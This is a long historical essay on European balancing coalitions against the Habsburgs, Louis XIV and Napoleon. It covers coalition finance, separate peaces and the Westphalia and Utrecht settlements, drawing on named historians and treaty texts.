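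The Reformation weakened these barriers. A Calvinist merchant, nobleman and weaver might have no common interest over taxes, but they shared preachers, a fear of persecution, and fellow believers abroad who could send money and soldiers. Compromise also became harder. A ruler of many peoples could once present himself differently to each, but a concession to Lutherans in Germany now looked like a betrayal to Catholics elsewhere. Charles seems to have understood part of this, since he wrote in 1546 that he expected an openly religious war to unite the Protestants against him.

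Religion can't fully explain what stopped the Habsburgs. By Nexon's own account, it played at best an indirect part in the Catalan and Portuguese revolts, which hurt Spain badly. Religious division also helped the Habsburgs. It split the Dutch provinces in 1579, to Philip's benefit, and it kept France, the dynasty's strongest rival, in civil war for most of the years from 1562 to 1598, leaving it barely able to act against them.

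A different difficulty for the balancing reading is deciding who was balancing. Maurice of Saxony was a prince with his own army and a treaty with France, but he was also the emperor's subject. Because the theory is about independent states under anarchy, scholars can count his 1552 campaign as a coalition war or exclude it as a rebellion. The case for balancing is stronger if they count it.

In the Netherlands, revolt and foreign war prolonged each other. The rebels held out from 1572 to 1585 without a major foreign army fighting beside them for long, so foreign balancing can't explain how the revolt survived its first years. By 1590 Spain had reconquered most of the south, and Philip then twice sent his best army from the Netherlands into France to stop Henry IV from securing the throne. In 1591, between the two expeditions, the Dutch recaptured Zutphen, Deventer and Nijmegen while Philip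 still gave priority to France.

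## What holds a coalition together, tested on the alliances against Louis XIV

The Habsburgs' enemies often fought at the same time but with little coordination, and in 1648 the Dutch made peace with Spain while France fought on.

Members of a balancing coalition have to share an aim, at least that of stopping the would-be hegemon. They normally promise not to make peace without their allies, and they contribute money or soldiers. A common enemy alone is not enough. In the 1680s Louis XIV of France secretly supported the Ottoman sultan, who was at war with Emperor Leopold I, the Austrian Habsburg ruler. Each gained when the other attacked Leopold, but they had no common war effort and either could make peace without the other.

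Largely the same states tried to combine against Louis several times in under fifty years. Their first attempt fell apart before the war it was meant to prevent began.

### The attack on the Dutch, 1672

In 1667 Louis invaded the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium. England, Sweden and the Dutch formed the Triple Alliance to stop him, and in 1668 he made peace, keeping some border towns. He blamed the Dutch and set out to win over their partners. In the secret Treaty of Dover (1670), Charles II of England agreed to join an attack on the Dutch in return for French money. Sweden accepted French subsidies in 1672, and Emperor Leopold promised to stay neutral. The allies had shared an aim, but they had no joint army or common funds, and Louis could offer England and Sweden more than the alliance did.

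French troops overran three of the seven Dutch provinces within weeks. The Dutch stopped them by flooding a belt of land in front of Holland, while their fleet kept the English from landing. Other states were slow to help, and the Dutch survived the worst of the attack largely on their own. Brandenburg sent troops in 1672, made a separate peace in 1673 and came back in 1674. Leopold and Spain allied with the Dutch in 1673, and Charles II left the war the next year because Parliament would not pay for it.

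The coalition that eventually formed had mixed aims. Denmark and Brandenburg mostly fought Sweden, France's ally, for its lands in northern Germany. The Dutch made peace first, in August 1678, and recovered all their territory. Spain settled a month later and lost Franche-Comté, on France's eastern border. Brandenburg and Denmark held out until 1679, when Louis made them return nearly everything they had taken from Sweden. The order of settlement does not fully explain these terms, since Spain was also much weaker than it had been. But a member that expects its allies to make peace has good reason to do so before them.

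### The Grand Alliance of 1689

Louis kept expanding after the peace. French courts approved his claims to territory along the border, and he took Strasbourg in 1681 and Luxembourg in 1684. Leopold, whose capital the Ottomans had besieged in 1683, temporarily accepted these gains. As his war against the Ottomans went better, he was freer to resist France, and in 1686 he joined Spain, Sweden and several German princes in the League of Augsburg.

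In September 1688 Louis invaded the Rhineland, hoping to win a favourable settlement quickly and to encourage the Ottomans to keep fighting. Gaume's *Commercial tensions and international relations* describes the invasion as an attempt to secure a lasting peace, which instead started a war that drained France. French troops devastated Mannheim, Heidelberg, Speyer and Worms. North German princes whom Louis had expected to stay out of the war mobilised against him.

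While the French army was fighting on the Rhine, the Dutch leader William of Orange crossed to England and overthrew his Catholic father-in-law, James II. England and the Dutch Republic, enemies in 1672, now had the same man directing their foreign policy. William wanted England partly because he feared France, but he succeeded because many English politicians wanted to be rid of James.

Leopold allied with the Dutch in May 1689, and William brought in England later that year. Leopold had first asked his theologians whether he could ally with a Protestant who had just deposed a Catholic king. The members of this Grand Alliance aimed to push France back to the borders of the mid-century treaties, restore the Duchy of Lorraine and make Louis recognise the Protestant succession in England. They promised not to make a separate peace. In a secret article, England and the Dutch agreed to support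 Leopold's claim to the Spanish empire when the childless Charles II of Spain died. Spain and Savoy, a duchy between France and Italy, joined in 1690.

William was the supreme commander throughout, according to The Past's *The Nine Years War*. Smaller rulers still demanded rewards for their help. Duke Ernest Augustus of Hanover wanted to become an elector of the Holy Roman Empire. He hired out regiments to the allies, listened to French proposals that he stay neutral, and withdrew some of his troops in 1691 when Emperor Leopold gave him too little. Leopold made him an elector in 1692, and he joined the alliance.

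France's army reached about 360,000 men, but strong fortresses made it hard for either side to follow up a victory. By 1693 both sides had begun to doubt that they could win, and Louis tried to settle with the allies one at a time. In 1696 he gave the fortress of Pinerolo back to Savoy, whose duke made a separate peace. The remaining allies had to accept a truce in Italy, which freed French troops to fight elsewhere. William no longer insisted on Leopold's claim to Spain, and he agreed terms at Ryswick in September 1697, once Louis had recognised him as king. Without English and Dutch money, Leopold could not continue for long, and he signed the following month.

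The promise not to make a separate peace had helped Leopold resist an earlier settlement, but it could not make Parliament keep paying for his war aims.

### How England paid for other people's soldiers

Early in 1672 Charles II, short of money for the attack on the Dutch, stopped repaying much of what he owed London's bankers. After 1688 Parliament made lending to the government safer by voting specific taxes to pay the interest. In 1694 investors lent £1.2 million at 8 per cent, and in return the government let them set up the Bank of England. They could sell their shares to other investors, so the government did not have to repay the loan quickly. New duties worth about £100,000 a year thus let the government spend £1.2 million at once. The national debt roughly doubled between 1697 and 1713.

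Contemporaries noticed the change. The English writer Charles Davenant thought victory would go to the prince who could best "find Money to feed, cloath and pay his Army" (quoted in Brandon 2018, *The Whole Art of War Is Reduced to Money*).

England paid for allied soldiers in two main ways. It hired foreign regiments directly, and it paid subsidies, which *Subsidies, Diplomacy and State Formation in Europe, 1494–1789* (Norrhem and Thomson, 2020) describes as transfers between sovereigns in return for military or political service. Treasury records on British History Online list 39,822 men entirely in English pay in 1705, some of them English and the rest foreigners whose rates of pay depended on treaties. Their estimated cost was £885,193, or about £22 a man, before subsidies. In December 1706, the next year's war was expected to cost about £6 million in all, according to British History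 Online. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, gives a theoretical total of about 150,000 troops available to Britain by 1709, including foreigners whom Britain paid for only in part.

The money also had to reach the armies. *Exploiting the Urban System?* (Graham and Kamp, 2021) describes how merchants and private agents, including John Drummond, arranged payments between London, Amsterdam and The Hague. The contractors Moses Machado and Jacob Pereira and their agents supplied grain to Dutch, British, Spanish and German troops.

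Austria could not borrow on this scale. When the Viennese financier Samuel Oppenheimer died in 1703, the treasury could repay only about half of the 11 million florins he had advanced since 1701. A rebellion in Hungary also cut its tax income, and Leopold came to depend on English and Dutch money. His allies used this dependence to press him for concessions to the Hungarian rebels.

### The Spanish inheritance

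After Ryswick, William negotiated with Louis, his former enemy, over Europe's largest territorial question, how to divide the Spanish empire. Under their first partition treaty, of 1698, Spain would go to Joseph Ferdinand, the young son of the ruler of Bavaria, but he died the next year. The second treaty, of 1700, gave Spain, its colonies and the Spanish Netherlands to Leopold's younger son, Archduke Charles, and the Italian lands to Louis's heir. The two kings had consulted neither Spain nor William's main ally, Leopold, who wanted the Italian lands above all.

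The Spanish king upset this plan with a new will shortly before he died in November 1700, according to *The peace of Utrecht and the balance of power* (Oxford University Press, 2014). He left the whole empire to Louis's grandson, Philip of Anjou, or to Archduke Charles if Louis refused. Louis accepted, and Philip became Philip V of Spain.

Even this did not produce a coalition at once. The Tory majority in the English Parliament did not want a war over the Spanish throne, and William had to recognise Philip. Then Louis registered Philip's right to the French throne, which raised the possibility of a union of the two crowns, and sent troops into the Dutch-held fortresses in the Spanish Netherlands. A French company won the contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America, and Louis restricted imports from England. Both threatened English trade, which mattered a great deal to many Tories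 who cared little about who ruled Spain.

England, the Dutch and Emperor Leopold signed a second Grand Alliance on 7 September 1701. According to Scriptorium's *Treaty of Alliance Between the Emperor and the Maritime Powers*, they aimed to recover the Spanish Netherlands as a barrier against France and to give Leopold Milan, Naples and Sicily. They did not commit to removing Philip from Spain. They agreed to negotiate peace only jointly. A few days later James II died in exile, and Louis recognised his son as king of England, which led more of the English to support war.

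New members came in on their own terms:

| Member | Joined | What it wanted | Peace with France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1701 | Spain's lands in Italy and the Netherlands | March 1714 |
| England (Great Britain from 1707) | 1701 | Trade with Spanish America, separate French and Spanish crowns, a Protestant succession | April 1713, after a secret agreement in 1711 |
| Dutch Republic | 1701 | Border fortresses and trade | April 1713 |
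| Prussia | 1702 | Recognition of its ruler's new title of king | April 1713 |
| Portugal | 1703 | Safer borders in Europe and Brazil, and Philip's removal from Spain | April 1713 |
| Savoy | 1703 | Part of the Duchy of Milan | April 1713 |

Portugal and Savoy both started on the French side. Portugal's harbours were valuable to the English and Dutch navies, and its king made the allies promise to put Archduke Charles on the Spanish throne. EBSCO says this changed the aim of the war. Leopold was reluctant to send troops to Spain when his main interest was Italy. The coalition had gained Portugal by committing itself to an aim that some members hardly wanted.

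### Britain makes its own terms

By 1709 allied victories had led Louis to negotiate. He was willing to give up a great deal, but he refused to help drive his grandson out of Spain. The talks failed, and that September the allies won at Malplaquet, the bloodiest battle of the war. Talks failed again in 1710.

That autumn the Tories won the British election after portraying their Whig opponents as warmongers profiting from the war. Shaw's (1952) introduction to Treasury records from the period describes a fall in public credit after the election put Robert Harley in charge. Investors evidently had more confidence in the outgoing ministers. Harley's government needed money to continue the war but had a mandate to end it.

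In April 1711 Leopold's successor, Joseph I, died without a son. His heir was his brother, Archduke Charles, the allies' candidate for the Spanish throne. If the allies succeeded, Charles would rule Spain, its American colonies, much of Italy, the southern Netherlands and Austria, and would probably be emperor too. This was close to what Charles V had held. The coalition had formed to keep France from dominating Europe, and it was now fighting to create another possible hegemon.

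British and French negotiators reached a secret preliminary agreement in October. Jonathan Swift, writing for the government, argued in the pamphlet *The Conduct of the Allies* that the Dutch and Austrians had left Britain to carry too much of the burden. The British then pushed the unwilling Dutch into a peace conference at Utrecht. The conference kept up the appearance of joint negotiation, but Britain and France settled most of the terms between themselves.

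In May 1712 the British government secretly ordered its commander, the Duke of Ormonde, to avoid battle, and let the French know. It also cut off subsidies. The Dutch took over the pay of German regiments that Britain had hired, but the remaining allies lost at Denain in July. Most of them made peace the following April. Charles, by then emperor, fought on until 1714, as Leopold had briefly held out after Ryswick.

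### The balance or separate gains?

Joseph's death gave the British government a respectable balance-of-power reason to leave the war. It can't have been the original reason, because Harley's ministers had already opened secret contacts with France. Britain also gained naval bases and trading privileges from its agreement with France. The danger of a new Habsburg empire probably made it easier to leave, and certainly made leaving easier to defend.

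The evidence about why members joined is similarly mixed. In March 1702 the House of Commons promised Queen Anne that it would help reduce "the exorbitant power of France", as British History Online records. According to EBSCO, the British and Dutch joined chiefly to preserve the balance of power, but many contemporaries thought the two countries wanted access to Spanish America. These motives are hard to separate, since a France that controlled Spain's trade would also have had more money for its army. Payment also doesn't prove that a member was indifferent to French power. The Duke of Hanover could have feared France and still held out for a title.

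Cases where preserving the balance of power conflicted with the allies' other aims are more revealing. In 1709 Louis was offering enough to end any immediate danger of French dominance, and a settlement would probably have met the allies' aims of 1701. They kept fighting for Spain because they had made promises to Portugal and to Charles, and because they doubted that Philip would leave without force.

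The result was still close to those aims. An older general history, *War of the Spanish Succession*, says the peace matched the treaty of 1701 unusually completely. France and Spain stayed under separate kings, and the Bourbons, the French royal family, lost more of the Spanish empire than William had once thought necessary. The members' separate ambitions affected how long the war lasted and which allies the others abandoned more than they affected whether Louis was stopped.

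Louis used much the same method in 1670, 1696 and 1711, offering one opponent something it valued more than the common cause. In 1670 he did this before the war, and the Dutch nearly lost their country. By 1696 and 1711, years of fighting had worn France down, and the allies who left could get a compromise peace without letting him dominate the continent. That might not have been true if the coalition had broken up earlier.

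## Why coalitions fail, tested on the wars against Napoleon

In the wars after the French Revolution, coalitions did break up early, and France came much closer to dominating the continent than it had under Louis XIV. By the summer of 1807, Austria, Prussia and Russia had all fought France, lost, and signed treaties on French terms. Britain was the only great power still at war with France.

The first two of the seven coalitions often counted against Napoleon formed before he ruled France. He was a 22-year-old artillery officer when the first went to war in 1792, and the second had been fighting for months before he seized power in November 1799. Five coalitions failed between 1792 and 1809, the sixth forced him to abdicate in 1814, and the seventh ended his return in 1815. Schneid (2011), in *The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, counts six and lists 1815 as a separate campaign,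 while Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts five under British leadership.

| Coalition | Main members | How it ended | What France took or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Dutch Republic, Piedmont-Sardinia | Prussia and Spain made peace at Basel (1795), Austria at Campo Formio (1797) | Took Belgium and the west bank of the Rhine; offered Prussia a neutral north Germany and Austria most of Venice's territory |
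| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew in 1799; Austria made peace at Lunéville (1801), Britain at Amiens (1802) | Made Austria confirm the losses of 1797 and give up Tuscany; let Britain keep Ceylon and Trinidad |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden, Naples | Austria made peace at Pressburg (December 1805) | Took Venetia for Napoleon's kingdom of Italy and the Tyrol for Bavaria; offered neutral Prussia Hanover |
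| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain, Sweden | Russia and Prussia made peace at Tilsit (July 1807) | Took about half of Prussia; offered Russia an alliance |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Austria made peace at Vienna (October 1809) | Took Austria's Adriatic coast, Salzburg and part of its Polish lands |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Britain, Austria, Sweden | No separate peace; Napoleon abdicated in April 1814 | Napoleon refused several compromises |
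| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | No separate peace; Napoleon abdicated again in June 1815 | Napoleon offered peace, and the allies ignored him |

### One opponent at a time

Around 1805, Austria had about 27 million people, Russia about 37 million and Prussia nearly 9 million, while France had roughly 30 million. But Austria, Russia and Prussia did not all fight Napoleon at the same time until August 1813.

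In the summer of 1805 Napoleon's main army was on the Channel coast, preparing to invade England. When Austria and Russia mobilised, he marched it to southern Germany and surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm in October, before the Russians could reach it. He entered Vienna in November and beat the Russians and the remaining Austrians at Austerlitz on 2 December. The fighting lasted about three months, and Schneid blames the allies' defeat on poor coordination.

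Prussia had stayed neutral, and when it fought in October 1806, Austria was out of the war and the Russians were still far away. Napoleon destroyed the main Prussian armies in one day, at Jena and Auerstedt, and defeated the Russians at Friedland the following June. In 1809 Austria asked both Prussia and Russia for help and got none. Russia, by then allied with France, sent an army into Austrian Poland instead.

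States can hesitate more safely in a slow war. Louis XIV's armies spent whole summers besieging fortresses, so Brandenburg could leave a coalition in 1673 and come back the next year without causing its allies to lose the war. In 1805, a government that wanted to see how the first battles went had only a few weeks to decide.

### Prussia and Hanover

Prussia's neutrality in 1805 depended partly on what it was offered. Hanover, in north-western Germany, belonged to George III of Britain, but French troops had occupied it since 1803. Napoleon offered it to Prussia in return for an alliance. In November, after French troops had marched through Prussian territory, the Prussian king, Frederick William III, instead promised the tsar that he would propose peace terms to Napoleon and join the coalition if Napoleon rejected them.

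The Prussian minister Haugwitz carried the terms but had not pressed them on Napoleon by the time of Austerlitz. Two weeks after the battle, Haugwitz signed an alliance with France under which Prussia was to receive Hanover. Prussia then tried to revise the treaty, but Britain had changed ministers and Napoleon saw a chance of peace there. *The Third Coalition*, an older history, quotes Napoleon's letter of 4 February 1806 to his foreign minister, Talleyrand. He wrote that if Charles James Fox, who favoured peace, was really at the Foreign Office, France could cede Hanover only as part of a general arrangement.

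Prussia had to accept harsher terms and close its ports to British ships, so Britain declared war on it. That summer Napoleon offered Hanover, which he had promised to Prussia, back to George III. Weapons and Warfare's *War of the Fourth Coalition (1806-1807)* lists this broken promise as a main reason Prussia decided to fight, along with the Confederation of the Rhine, a league of German states that Napoleon controlled.

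Napoleon gave up nothing of his own by offering Hanover to Prussia. The offer helped keep Prussia out of the war when its army might have mattered most, and then cut it off from Britain. Historians disagree about whether Prussia would have fought in 1805 without the offer. Bribes work best on governments already inclined to wait, and Frederick William badly wanted to avoid a war.

### Quarrels over Poland and Germany

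Prussia and Austria went to war with France in 1792 as allies, but they were rivals in Germany and both had claims on Poland. According to *The Wars of Napoleon*, Prussia kept most of its troops in the east to gain as much Polish land as it could, and made peace with France in 1795, the year of the last partition. Catherine II of Russia detested the Revolution but was too busy in Poland to send an army against it. Prussia and Russia could be fairly sure of what they would gain in Poland, while the danger from France was still uncertain and distant.

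The second coalition included Russia. In 1799 a Russian and Austrian army reconquered much of what Napoleon had won in northern Italy, but the allies fell out over what to do with it. Austria wanted territory, while Tsar Paul wanted to restore the former rulers. Russia withdrew that year, and Napoleon defeated Austria the following year. Britain had meanwhile been trying to broker a deal over Poland between Austria, Prussia and Russia. Whiteneck thinks this negotiation did more to break up the coalition than any French attempt to divide it.

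Britain and Russia agreed in April 1805 to drive the French out of Holland, Switzerland and northern Italy, but the tsar was unhappy with the terms. According to Weapons and Warfare, he complained that the British subsidy was much smaller than he had expected, that it was still unsettled who should hold Malta, and that Austria and Prussia stood to make large gains in the eventual peace.

Schneid's general criticism is that the allies settled their separate objectives before they had any prospect of beating France. Napoleon played on their rivalries, and he also gave smaller German states a reason to support him. After Austerlitz, Bavaria received the Tyrol and became a kingdom, and its ruler might have to give up these gains if the allies won.

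### Forced allies and the Continental System

A defeated state often had to fight for France. Spain made peace in 1795 and joined France against Britain the next year. In 1812 Prussia and Austria both sent troops with Napoleon into Russia. Each French victory could therefore remove an army from the coalition and add one to the French side.

Whiteneck regards these alliances as submission under military threat. Schneid agrees that France dominated them but says they also rested on mutual interests, and he points out that Napoleon's allies stood by him in 1809, when they had a chance to weaken him. Coercion and mutual interest are hard to separate in Spain's case, because French troops had occupied Catalonia, but the Spanish minister Godoy also saw an opportunity to recover ground from Britain overseas.

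Napoleon could not invade Britain after the Royal Navy destroyed a French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar in October 1805. In November 1806 he therefore banned trade with Britain throughout the territory he controlled and pressed his allies to do the same. He hoped this policy, the Continental System, would ruin British exports and with them the government's ability to pay for coalitions.

Napoleon's ban on trade with Britain worked only if nearly every port in Europe enforced it, so neutral countries and half-hearted allies became targets. French troops invaded Portugal in 1807, and Napoleon replaced the Spanish king with his own brother in 1808. The Spanish revolt gave Britain an ally on the continent and a place to land an army, and it tied down French troops for six years. In 1810 Napoleon annexed Holland and the coast of north-western Germany.

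Russia had joined the System after Tilsit, although its landowners had sold timber, hemp and grain to Britain. At the end of 1810 Tsar Alexander opened his ports to neutral ships, which often carried British goods. Schneid also stresses that Napoleon often acted without consulting Alexander. The German annexations included the duchy of Oldenburg, whose ruling family was related to the tsar, and Russia received no compensation. The economic damage was probably not the whole problem. Schneid cites research showing that many port merchants moved their business inland and that trade within the French-controlled area grew.

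Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 partly to force it back into the Continental System, his embargo on British trade. The embargo was meant to cut off Britain's money, but it had given Britain two important allies.

### Money without enough soldiers

According to figures in Whiteneck, Britain gave its allies £9.5 million in subsidies for 1793–1802 (a little under £1 million a year) and £23.25 million for 1803–12 (about £2.3 million a year). In the 1805 treaty, it promised Russia £1.25 million a year for every 100,000 men Russia deployed, or £12.50 a man.

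This money helped Austria and Russia keep armies in the field, but it could not ensure that they arrived at the same place at the same time. After Ulm, Austria needed a second army, and the Russian one was late. Whiteneck explains that Britain could not easily supply the soldiers itself, because it would have had to land a force large enough to fight a major battle almost at once, or first find a safe base where it could build one up. Spain and Portugal provided such a base from 1808, but they were far from Vienna. In 1809 Britain also landed about 40,000 men at Walcheren, on the Dutch coast, but they arrived after Napoleon had beaten the Austrians at Wagram, and fever crippled the force.

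### What changed between 1812 and 1814

Napoleon took roughly 600,000 men into Russia, many of them from allied and conquered states, and lost most of them. His losses gave the other powers an opening, but Sked notes in *Wars of Liberation* that Napoleon assembled a new army of 400,000 and still controlled Europe from the Channel to the Elbe.

General Yorck, who commanded the Prussian troops serving with the French, made a truce with the Russians in December 1812 without the permission of his king, Frederick William. The king ordered Yorck's arrest, but two months later he allied with Russia himself. Napoleon beat the Russians and Prussians twice in May 1813, and both sides accepted a truce in June.

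Austria had so far stayed out and now offered to mediate on modest terms. Napoleon would have to return its Adriatic provinces, let Prussia grow, allow the partition of the Duchy of Warsaw (the Polish state he had created in 1807) and restore the free cities of northern Germany. France could keep Belgium, the west bank of the Rhine and a dominant position in Italy. Napoleon refused, and Austria declared war in August.

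Allied commanders had meanwhile agreed a plan at Trachenberg, in Silesia. Whichever army met Napoleon himself would retreat, while the others attacked the forces under his marshals. He won at Dresden at the end of August, but within about two weeks his subordinates had lost four battles elsewhere. In October the allied armies converged on Leipzig and defeated him with far larger numbers, forcing him to abandon Germany.

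The armies were also mixed. The largest contained Austrians, Russians and Prussians under an Austrian commander, Schwarzenberg. Schneid argues that this stopped any one government from pulling out and endangering the rest, as Russia had in 1799. Mixing the armies also let each government see whether its allies were taking part.

The allies became less united once they were winning. Klemens von Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, wanted to offer France peace with borders on the Rhine and the Alps, terms most of his allies thought too generous. In February 1814, after the allies had invaded France, Napoleon won several battles in quick succession and some Austrians again wanted to settle. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, had come to the continent to hold the coalition together.

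The result was the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814 and signed about a week later. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, prints the text. Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons, and to negotiate and make peace only by common consent. Britain would pay the other three £5 million for 1814, split equally and paid monthly. Once peace came, Austria and Prussia would receive two more months' money and Russia four, to bring their troops home.

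The treaty also covered the period after the war. For twenty years, if France attacked one of the four, each of the others would send 50,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry within two months of a request. Britain could pay instead, at £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, which comes to £1.3 million a year.

Chaumont banned separate peace, but so had the Grand Alliance against Louis XIV in 1701, and Britain broke that ban ten years later. Chaumont's subsidy of £5 million for 450,000 men came to about £11 each, slightly less than Britain had offered Russia in 1805. The new terms were a fixed number of troops from every member and a promise of help after the war, so a state had less reason to fear that its allies would go home and leave it next to a recovering France. It's impossible to know how well the treaty would have held in a long war, because Napoleon abdicated about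 a month after it was signed. The treaty also can't explain the victory at Leipzig, which came five months before it.

Napoleon helped the allies by refusing to compromise. He did not accept the offer of the Rhine frontier while it was open, and early in 1814 he rejected a return to the borders of 1792. Metternich later claimed that Napoleon had told him, during the 1813 truce, that hereditary monarchs could survive many defeats but he could not. Metternich probably embellished the story, but a general who had taken power in a coup could plausibly have feared a humiliating peace for that reason. Louis XIV had given each opponent something it could accept. By 1813 Napoleon was hardly trying to do the same, and few governments would have trusted him after his treatment of Prussia over Hanover.

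The victors let Napoleon keep his title, and Napoleon-Empire's *Treaty of Fontainebleau, April 11, 1814* shows that they gave him the island of Elba as a sovereign principality for life. He escaped in February 1815. The four allies had nearly gone to war with one another over Poland and Saxony at the peace conference in Vienna, but their representatives were still there, and each power again promised 150,000 men. British, Dutch, German and Prussian troops defeated him at Waterloo in June, before the main Austrian and Russian armies could take part.

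### Did states balance against Napoleon?

Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argued that states did not balance against Napoleonic France "at least until the end (1813-1815)". They thought France was as serious a threat as the Soviet Union after 1945, against which states did balance. They rejected the usual explanation for the difference, which is that the world had two great powers after 1945 and several in Napoleon's time. In their view, neither system had only two major powers, though both had one main source of danger.

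In Whiteneck's summary of their explanation, Napoleon combined rewards for staying out of coalitions with threats that each new victory made more believable. A government could do better by accepting his offer than by joining a coalition that might lose. They drew heavily on Paul Schroeder, the historian who doubted that balancing was states' usual response.

Whiteneck replied that they had begun their analysis too late. He treats 1792–1815 as one struggle, in which France threatened its neighbours from the beginning. He argues that Austria, Prussia and Russia seemed to bandwagon with France because it had defeated them, and that they went back to fighting when they could. In his view, the long-term bandwagoning was with Britain, which over the previous fifty years had built a network of trade agreements that gave other states a reason to follow its lead. He sees balancing against France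 as a short-term part of following Britain.

He illustrates the argument with two games between France and a continental state such as Austria. France either offers a reward or threatens punishment, and Austria either joins the coalition or stays out. Each side ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the cells below, Austria's ranking comes first.

| | France offers a reward | France threatens |
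|---|---|---|
| *Britain not actively involved* | | |
| Austria stays out | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Austria joins | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| *Britain actively involved* | | |
| Austria stays out | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Austria joins | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

France does better by threatening in both games, whatever Austria does. Without British help, Austria responds to a threat by staying out, its second-worst outcome, because joining would be its worst. With British help, joining under threat becomes its best outcome, so it joins. The conclusion depends entirely on this change in ranking, and Whiteneck has no independent measure of how much difference British help made. The game also leaves out the other continental powers. In 1805 Britain was ready to pay both Austria and Prussia, but only Austria fought.

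Whiteneck's historical evidence is stronger for some countries than for others. Austria fits his argument best, since it fought France in 1792, 1799, 1805, 1809 and 1813 and lost the first four times. Prussia fits badly. He says it left the first coalition in 1793 because of its losses, but it made peace in 1795, when most of its army was in the east, and then stayed neutral for eleven years. He also says it declared war in 1809, which it did not. He attributes two of the ten departures he lists to causes other than French force, one to a quarrel over Poland and the other to Tsar Paul's dislike of Britain. His list also leaves out states that never joined a coalition, such as Prussia in 1805, because it covers only departures.

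According to Whiteneck, Britain spent 22 years at war with France, Russia 13½, Austria 13 and Prussia 8. The figure for Russia is hard to reconcile with Schneid's dates, which suggest about six years.

British leadership seems a doubtful explanation for 1813 in particular. British money was important, but Britain took little part in the eastern powers' discussions until that November, after Leipzig. Whiteneck says the allies gave Wellington command of their forces because Britain had no ambitions on the continent. Wellington commanded in Spain and later at Waterloo, but Schwarzenberg commanded at Leipzig.

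Austria's decision to join that August is perhaps the best test of the two explanations. Britain was as committed to the war in the spring, when Austria stayed out, as in the summer. By August, however, Napoleon had turned down terms that would have left him the strongest ruler in Europe, which fits Rosecrance and Lo's emphasis on what he offered. But Austria also used the truce to finish mobilising, and might have fought that autumn whatever he replied.

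## Peace settlements meant to prevent the next hegemon

At Chaumont in 1814 the allies promised to fight France again if it attacked any of them within twenty years. A peace settlement can also try to prevent such a war by taking land from the strongest state, strengthening its neighbours, or stopping two crowns from passing to one ruler. If a state bids for hegemony anyway, the settlement may still make it easier to form a coalition against it. Buffer states give several powers something to lose early on, and a guarantee gives each power more reason to expect that the others will join.

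European rulers attempted this on a large scale after the wars against the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon.

| | Westphalia, 1648 | Utrecht and Rastatt, 1713–14 | Paris and Vienna, 1814–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory moved | Austrian rights in Alsace to France; western Pomerania, Bremen and Verden to Sweden | Spanish Netherlands, Milan, Naples and Sardinia to Austria; Gibraltar and Minorca to Britain | Most of the Duchy of Warsaw to Russia; the Rhineland and part of Saxony to Prussia; Lombardy and Venetia to Austria |
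| Buffers | None by design | Dutch garrisons in what was now the Austrian Netherlands | An enlarged Netherlands, a neutral Switzerland and a stronger Sardinia around France |
| Dynastic bars | None | No joint ruler of France and Spain | No Bonaparte on the French throne |
| Guarantees | Every party to defend every article | Renunciations inside the treaties; an alliance in 1718 to enforce them | A four-power alliance against France; no duty to defend the rest of the map |
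| Treatment of the loser | The emperor kept his title and most of his lands | France kept most of its conquests in Europe but lost land in North America | Borders of 1790, an indemnity and an occupation, then a place among the great powers |
| Meeting again | An imperial assembly, for Germany only | Occasional congresses in the 1720s | Congresses until 1822, then conferences as needed |
| Next bid | Louis XIV, 1667 | Napoleon, 1799 | Germany, 1914 or 1933 |

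### Westphalia

The Westphalian treaties restrained the Habsburgs mainly by changing how the Holy Roman Empire worked. According to the excerpts in German History in Documents and Images, the emperor needed the consent of the princes and cities to declare war, raise taxes or make alliances for the Empire. Each prince could ally with foreign states, but not against the emperor, the Empire or the peace. The treaties also separated the two branches of the dynasty by requiring the emperor to stay out of France's continuing war with Spain.

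Every party promised to defend the whole treaty against anyone who broke it. If three years of peaceful efforts failed to settle a dispute, all the others had to help the injured party "with word and deed".

This did little against France, the next would-be hegemon, which was itself one of the parties. The settlement had weakened the Habsburgs but strengthened France, giving it the fortress of Breisach, on the east bank of the Rhine, and the right to keep a garrison in Philippsburg. One clause transferred the Austrian rights in Alsace to France with full sovereignty, while another required the French king to leave Strasbourg its existing liberty. Louis XIV's courts exploited such ambiguities, and when he seized Strasbourg in 1681, the other parties did not combine to make him give it back.

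Many textbooks date the modern system of sovereign states from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. *The non-Westphalian peace* (Oxford University Press, 2014) argues that the treaties neither state a general principle of state sovereignty nor mention a balance of power. The clauses usually cited concern the Holy Roman Empire's constitution, and they mostly confirmed the princes' existing rights. Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, argues that scholars of international relations have been comparing the present with a largely imaginary past. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, traces the current sense of the phrase "Westphalian system" to the late 1960s.

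The critics seem right about the texts. The congress may still have been important, and Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede" regards it as the model for later conferences on European security. But the negotiators spent so much effort on German church property and princely titles that the congress is weak evidence that they were designing a balance for all of Europe.

### Utrecht

By 1713 governments were writing the balance of power into treaties. Article 2 of the peace between Britain and Spain, as Oxford University Press notes, made preserving that balance a condition of peace in Europe. Philip V of Spain gave up his claim to the French throne, and the French princes gave up their claims to the Spanish throne. The treaty between Britain and France, in the translation on Heraldica's *The Treaties of Utrecht (1713)*, justifies these renunciations on the grounds that a union of France and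 Spain would be incompatible with Europe's security and liberties.

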